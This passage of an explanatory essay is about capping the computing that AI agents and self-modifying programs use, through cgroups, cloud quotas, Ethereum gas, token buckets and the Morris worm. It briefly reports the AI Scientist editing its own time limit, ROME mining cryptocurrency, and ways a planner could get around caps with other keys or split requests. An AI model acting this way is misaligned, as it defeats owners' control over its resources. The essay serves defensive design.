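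*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the problem extends beyond self-modifying software. Standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists and computer scientists use to model rational agents, become inconsistent when the agents can reason about themselves in this way. The paper offers two new logics that avoid the contradiction.

### Learned models and the open internet

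The arithmetic that a language model performs is fairly easy to bound. The work for each token depends on the model's size and the length of the text, not on what the text means, so capping both also caps the arithmetic. Proving anything about what the model will request is much harder. If the planner were built on a language model, the company would want to prove that no list of addresses, road report or email could lead it to request a thousand servers.

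A proof can follow the loops and conditions in ordinary code one at a time, but a learned model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting together. Many neural networks contain units that pass on a positive number and replace a negative one with zero. Each unit has two possible modes, so 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of modes, and large models have many more units. Verification tools can treat large groups of combinations together, but their results are still modest. In VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for such tools that held its sixth round in 2025, a typical task is to prove that no small change to an image will alter the label a network gives it.

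Even with better tools, someone would have to write a definition of an excessive request that covers every text the model might produce. Further training would also change the weights, so the proof would no longer apply. Chlipala considers it an open question whether systems that rely mainly on deep learning can meet a good definition of alignment, roughly that a system acts as its designers intend. He suggests also considering intelligent systems designed to be easier to specify and verify.

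An internet connection also limits what can be proved. A Gödel machine's axioms have to include whatever is known about how the environment responds, and nobody can write accurate axioms for every company that sells computing. Even if a proof establishes that the planner sends at most three requests a night, it can't establish how much work those requests cause on other people's machines.

For these reasons, proof is most promising for the ordinary code around a model, such as the program that receives its requests for servers. The main obstacle has been the labour. The team that verified seL4, a small operating system kernel, reported in 2009 that verifying about 8,700 lines of code had taken some 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years.

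AI may remove much of that labour. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects it to make formal verification mainstream in software engineering. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues asked language models to write programs and prove that they met formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, and on 27% in Lean, where the model has to supply more of the proof. Models have improved a great deal since, so these figures are probably out of date. But the benchmark supplied the specifications, and a company would have to write its own.

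Erik Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* (2025) applies the idea of proof-carrying code to AI agents. The model writes its plan as a short program, and a checker verifies that the plan obeys the owner's policy before any of it runs. The planner might propose to rent eight servers, run them for two hours and release them. The checker can confirm that this comes to 16 server-hours, within the limit of 20, without analysing the model that wrote the plan. If snow closes the roads halfway through the night, the planner has to submit a new plan, which the checker tests against the four server-hours left.

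## Enforcing a limit when demand rises suddenly

An owner can limit a program's use of computing resources without proving anything about its code. A meter counts what the program uses, and a hard cap prevents the program from getting more once the count reaches a limit. The same meter works for ordinary code, a learned model or a new version that the program has just written of itself. But the meter and cap have to act quickly, because a rewrite that lets the program copy itself or spread over more machines can multiply demand within minutes.

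### Meters and caps in Linux and the cloud

Linux can enforce resource limits through a feature called control groups. *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015) describes how an administrator puts a process into a group and writes the group's limits into files. Any process that the original one starts begins in the same group, so the limits cover all its descendants on that machine. A group can contain smaller groups, but none of them can loosen a limit on the larger one.

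The effect of reaching a limit depends on the resource. For processor time, the administrator sets how much a group of processes may use in each period. A group allowed 200,000 microseconds in each 100,000-microsecond period can use the equivalent of two processors. If it tries to use more, its processes wait for the next period, so the program slows down but keeps running.

Memory has two limits. When a group of processes exceeds the lower limit, the kernel slows the processes and tries to reclaim memory from them. If the group reaches the upper limit and the kernel can't reclaim enough memory, it normally kills a process in the group. Memory use can briefly exceed the upper limit.

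A separate limit caps the number of processes in a group, and once the group reaches it, any attempt to start another process fails. Heo explains that a fork bomb, a program that keeps launching copies of itself, is likely to use up the available process numbers before it reaches a memory limit. A process limit would have contained the AI Scientist's script that kept relaunching itself. But all of these limits default to "max", meaning no limit, until somebody sets them.

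Cloud providers enforce quotas in a similar way, usually by account. If the delivery company's quota is 20 servers, the route planner's request for a twenty-first fails. Providers often set initial quotas to protect their own capacity, so a quota may be far above what the customer wants to pay for. A quota also limits only how many servers run at once, so the route planner could run all 20 continuously and use 14,400 server-hours in a 30-day month.

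### Prepaid computing on Ethereum

Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a shared record of payments and programs, runs code that anyone can submit. Because of the halting problem, it can't always be determined in advance whether such code will stop, so Ethereum makes each sender pay for a limited amount of computing, measured in units called gas.

The Ethereum Foundation's *The Latest EVM* (2014) describes an early version of such a limit. The sender states a maximum number of steps, and the network immediately deducts the price of all those steps from the sender's balance. A counter then falls by one at every step, and the program stops if the counter reaches zero. If the program finishes early, the network refunds the sender for the unused steps.

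Today different operations use different amounts of gas. A simple payment takes 21,000 units, according to Ethereum's guide *Gas and fees*, so a sender who allows 50,000 gets 29,000 back. If a program runs out of gas halfway, the network keeps the fee but reverses every change the program made, so that half-finished work doesn't corrupt the shared record. The delivery company could similarly keep last night's routes in place until the planner finishes the new ones, though it couldn't take back an email the planner had already sent.

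The sender chooses a transaction's gas limit, which protects the sender's money but doesn't protect other users. Ethereum groups transactions into blocks, each with its own gas limit, and a single transaction could once use a block's entire limit. *EIP-7825* (Rebuffo and Wahrstätter, 2024) proposed a cap of 16,777,216 units of gas per transaction to prevent this, and the network adopted it in a December 2025 upgrade. In a block of 36 million units, one transaction can now use at most 47%.

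A meter can also undercount the work a program does. The Ethereum Foundation's *Fusaka Mainnet Announcement* (2025) explains that the same upgrade tripled the general charge for one operation used in cryptography because the old charge didn't accurately reflect the work involved. Until then, a program could make the network do more work than its gas paid for.

### Why an alarm isn't a cap

An alarm tells somebody that use has passed a threshold, but use keeps rising until that person does something. Suppose the planner's lineage doubles its number of servers every 5 minutes, and the company's alarm goes off at 100. Somebody has to see the message, decide whether it is a mistake, find the right account and stop the servers. If that takes 30 minutes, use doubles six more times and reaches

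100 × 2^(30/5) = 6,400 servers.

The lineage uses about 757 server-hours during that half hour, compared with at most 50 under a hard cap of 100 servers. If the response takes an hour and the cloud company has enough servers to rent, the lineage reaches 409,600 servers and uses about 49,000 server-hours.

The company could set the alarm lower. If use doubles every T minutes and people take d minutes to react, keeping use below a limit L requires an alarm at

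L / 2^(d/T).

In this example, the alarm has to go off at 15 servers to keep the planner below 1,000. But the planner might reasonably use ten servers for the last hour of an ordinary night, and a few more when it snows. The alarm would often be false, and staff would learn to ignore it.

Alarms work much better when growth is slow. If usage doubles once a day instead of every 5 minutes, it rises only from 100 servers to about 101 during the same half-hour delay. An alarm based on the bill takes longer to go off, because charges can take hours to appear.

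### Letting some bursts through

A hard cap low enough to stop a runaway program may also stop a useful burst of work. One compromise is a token bucket, a rate limit that lets a program save up some unused allowance. The bucket holds at most b tokens and gains r tokens an hour. Each server-hour uses one token. When the bucket is empty, the program has to wait.

Over t hours, the planner can use at most

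b + rt

server-hours, because the bucket can't contain more than b at the start and can't gain more than rt afterwards. With b = 20 and r = 10 an hour, three hours allow 50 server-hours. Linux offers something similar for processor time, letting a group save part of its unused allowance, though the default amount is zero.

The bound grows with time. The bucket allows 120 server-hours in a ten-hour night and 7,220 in a 30-day month, so a company that wants a monthly ceiling has to set one separately. The bucket also doesn't limit how many servers run at once. A full bucket of 20 server-hours is enough to run 1,200 servers for one minute.

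The controls below differ in how they handle two bursts of demand. In the useful burst, snow has closed some roads and the planner needs 40 server-hours between five and six in the morning. In the runaway burst, a faulty rewrite makes the planner double its servers every 5 minutes.

| Control | Useful burst | Runaway burst |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap of 20 servers | Gets 20 of the 40 server-hours before the deadline | Stays at 20 servers until somebody stops it |
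| Token bucket holding 20, refilling at 10 an hour | Gets 30 of the 40 | Empties the bucket, then uses 10 server-hours an hour |
| Queue for 20 servers | Gets all 40, but finishes at seven | Keeps 20 servers busy while waiting jobs pile up |
| Automatic pause above 20 servers | Stops until somebody restarts it | Stops soon after passing 20 |
| Human approval above 20 servers | Gets all 40 if somebody answers in time | Stays at 20 unless somebody approves it by mistake |

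The first four controls respond only to the amount of use, so they can't tell the two bursts apart. A person might be able to, but would need better evidence than the amount of use. Heo gives the example of a program that writes data from a network to a file. The program may fill all the available memory yet run just as well with very little. Linux also reports how much a shortage slows a program down, which is a more useful signal. For the planner, the approver could look at how much the last few server-hours had shortened the routes.

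Human approval also fails if the planner can split its request. If only requests for more than 20 servers need approval, the planner can make five requests for 15 each. The threshold therefore has to apply to the total number of servers running.

An automatic pause does less harm if the work can continue afterwards. Linux can freeze a control group, which stops all its processes but keeps them in memory. It can also kill the whole group, including any processes that are just starting. Freezing is better when nobody knows yet whether a burst of demand is useful, although the frozen processes still take up memory and a rented server still costs money.

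Heo recommends relying mainly on the lower memory limit, because slowing a group gives a monitoring program time to grant more memory or end the job. The company could limit servers the same way, slowing new requests above 20 servers and pausing the planner at 40.

Ethereum also uses price to manage bursts. After a completely full block, the base fee per unit of gas rises by 12.5%, so six full blocks in a row double it and 50 multiply it by about 360. A sender with urgent work can still pay the higher fee. A runaway program that ignores cost will continue until its balance is empty, so the fee sets a firm limit only if the program's balance is firmly capped.

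### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that spreads copies of itself from machine to machine. It overloaded computers across the United States, even though it had its own limit on copies. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit's judgment on his criminal appeal, Morris wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. He intended the worm to use little computing time, so that it wouldn't interfere with other work or attract attention.

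The Morris worm didn't rewrite its code, but it did change how many copies of itself were running, and Morris knew that too many copies would crash a machine. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) and Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm* are both based on reconstructions of the worm's code. A new copy normally looked for another copy on the same machine. If it found one, the two exchanged random numbers to decide which would quit.

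If every copy had taken part in the check and the loser had quit at once, about one copy would have remained on each machine. But one copy in seven, chosen at random, skipped the check and all later ones. According to the court's judgment, which describes this exception slightly differently, Morris added it because he feared that administrators would protect their machines by making them falsely report that they already had a copy. He also underestimated how often copies would reach a machine that was already infected.

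Because of the exception, the check slowed the growth but set no upper limit. If n copies arrive at a machine and each has a one-in-seven chance of becoming permanent, an average of n/7 will stay. Seventy arrivals leave about ten permanent copies, and 700 leave about 100.

Other features made the problem worse. A copy that lost the draw didn't quit until it had done a certain amount of password guessing. Each new copy also lacked its parent's record of infected machines, so it kept trying to infect them. Spafford found that any error during the check also made a copy permanent. Errors may have been most common on overloaded machines, where the check mattered most.

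Seeley's timeline for the main computer science machine at the University of Utah shows how quickly the copies accumulated. The worm arrived at 20:49. The average number of jobs running or waiting to run was normally between 0.5 and 2 at that hour, but it had risen to 5 by 21:21 and 16 by 22:01. At 22:06 the machine reached its maximum of 100 runnable processes and became unusable.

That maximum was a hard cap, but it applied to the whole machine, so the worm used up everyone else's share. If the worm's processes had been in a control group with their own limit, the other users could have kept working. Jeff Forys, who worked at the university, killed the copies at 22:20, but new infections soon pushed the load even higher, and he shut the machine down at 22:49.

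The warning also failed. Morris contacted a friend at Harvard, who shortly after midnight posted anonymous instructions for stopping the worm. Seeley says the instructions took almost two days to arrive, because a gateway that should have passed them on was shut down to fight the worm. The court blamed the delay on a clogged network. On either account, the instructions depended on the network that the worm had disrupted. To be able to stop a runaway program, an operator needs a separate connection that the program can't fill up.

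### What the limit counts

A limit on each process would have missed most of the worm's total use. The worm regularly started a new process and ended the old one, so most processes used little processor time, though Spafford saw a few that had used more than 600 seconds. A control group avoids this problem by counting all the processes together.

However, a control group covers only one machine. If the planner starts a copy on a second server, the first server's group doesn't include it. A quota on the cloud account covers the copy, along with everything else the company runs in that account. But if five departments each have an account with a quota of 20 servers, a planner with keys to all five can run 100. A limit on the whole organisation would cover all five accounts, but not computing that the planner bought from another provider or a copy on somebody else's machine.

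Even on a single machine, a group's limit may not cover all the resources its programs use. If the planner sends a heavy calculation to the accounts department's database, the processor time counts against the database's group. Heo also notes that when processes in different groups use the same area of memory, no one can predict which group the kernel will count it against.

It is safest to set limits at several levels. Suppose the planner has ten sub-agents, each allowed five servers, inside a group limited to 20 servers. The individual limits add up to 50, but the group never exceeds 20. This solves the problem of sub-agents each inheriting a full copy of the planner's budget, as long as they all run where the group limit applies.

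### Who can change the limit

A cap limits a program only if the program can't raise it. Go's start-up routine raises its own soft limit, and the AI Scientist tried to edit the time limit on its experiments. On Linux, an administrator can let a less privileged user organise processes inside a group and divide up its resources, but that user shouldn't have permission to change the group's own limits and can't move processes out of the group.

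Commercial services don't always separate the two. In December 2025, the security company OX Security reported a flaw in Cursor, a tool for writing software with AI. ITPro's *Developer accidentally spends company’s entire Cursor budget in one sitting* describes how one of OX Security's developers used up the company's monthly Cursor budget within hours. He then found that he could raise the organisation's spending limit to more than $1 million without being an administrator, and that the administrator wasn't notified. Spending caps were off by default, and charges appeared hours or days later.

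OX Security sells security services and has an interest in publicising such flaws, but its description of this one is specific. An agent acting through that developer's account might have been able to make the same change. OX Security raised similar concerns about Amazon Bedrock, a service that supplies language models. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, replied that customers can set quotas and budgets and decide who may change the quotas. A customer can therefore have an effective cap, but only by configuring it correctly.

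The company can give the planner a key that starts and stops servers but can't change quotas, create new keys or open accounts. The key can expire at six each morning. The company should store the administrator's key where the planner can't read it, unlike the key that the Codex customer left in his project's files. Any change to a limit should also alert someone other than the person who made the change.

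Payment needs its own limit. A stored company card may allow far more spending than any one job needs. A prepaid balance or a low-limit card caps the loss, much as gas does, but a prepaid balance protects less if the provider lets customers go below zero and bills them later.

The company must also decide what happens if the meter breaks. If the system grants every request when it can't read the meter, a fault removes the cap, just as errors in the worm's check removed its limit. If it refuses every request, a fault may leave the drivers without routes. Refusal is safer for a program that can double its use every 5 minutes, and a small fixed allowance would let the planner still produce simple routes.

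### Limits outside the owner's control

All these limits depend on an owner who sets them, so they don't stop a program whose owner wants it to spread, or one that opens its own account. Cloud providers can check customers' identities to make opening an account harder. Models had trouble with such checks in the UK AI Security Institute's tests of self-replication.

An identity check at sign-up doesn't stop a program that uses a stolen key to an account that has already passed the check. It also does little if one provider checks strictly and another accepts any working payment card. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers, but it hadn't issued a final rule by the end of 2025. The proposal was mainly about foreign misuse of American servers and wouldn't have limited how much computing an identified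 customer could buy.

Some researchers want AI chips themselves to record or restrict how much computing is done on them. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips save occasional records of the models they train, so that inspectors could later check how much computing an owner had used for training. In 2024, James Petrie described a chip that stops working without a current licence from a regulator. If each licence covered a fixed amount of calculation, the chip would stop after using that amount and need a new licence to continue.

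As of late 2026, metering of this kind is still mainly a proposal. Location checks are closer to practical use. Nvidia announced optional software for them in December 2025, and a bill introduced in the US Congress that year would require them for exported AI chips. But a chip's location doesn't show which program is using the chip or how much work that program has done.

Chip meters would also be too coarse for the delivery company. Their designers are mostly concerned with large training runs, which need thousands of chips for weeks. A regulator would probably never notice a planner that rented 40 servers instead of 20. And a meter on each chip can't cap a lineage spread over many owners' chips unless somebody combines the readings and knows which work belongs to which program.

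### What a cap leaves untouched

A cap doesn't reduce a program's demand for computing. Suppose the company limits the planner to 20 server-hours a night at $1 each. With the satiable goal, the planner's demand is only 9.4 server-hours, so it would gain nothing by getting around the cap. With the square-root goal, its demand is 250,000. Twenty server-hours give it a net value of about $4,450 a night, compared with $250,000 without the cap. It would therefore gain about $245,500 a night by finding another key, persuading someone to raise the cap or sending work where the meter doesn't count it.

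The company can reduce that incentive by keeping the cap and adding a price for server use to the planner's goal. At about $112 per server-hour, the square-root planner's demand is 20 servers. The cap then limits use only if a rewrite raises that demand, in which case it holds use at 20 while the company works out a new price.

A cap also doesn't control what the program does with the resources it has. ROME mined cryptocurrency on processors that its owner had already set aside for training, so limiting the number of processors wouldn't have prevented the mining, which a firewall detected. Similarly, a route planner with 20 server-hours could use one to plan routes and 19 to guess passwords, and the meter would show the same total as if it had used all 20 to plan routes.

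A cap also does not limit how much the program can achieve. If the planner rewrote itself to be 52 times as efficient, it would do work that once took 1,040 server-hours while its metered use stayed at 20.
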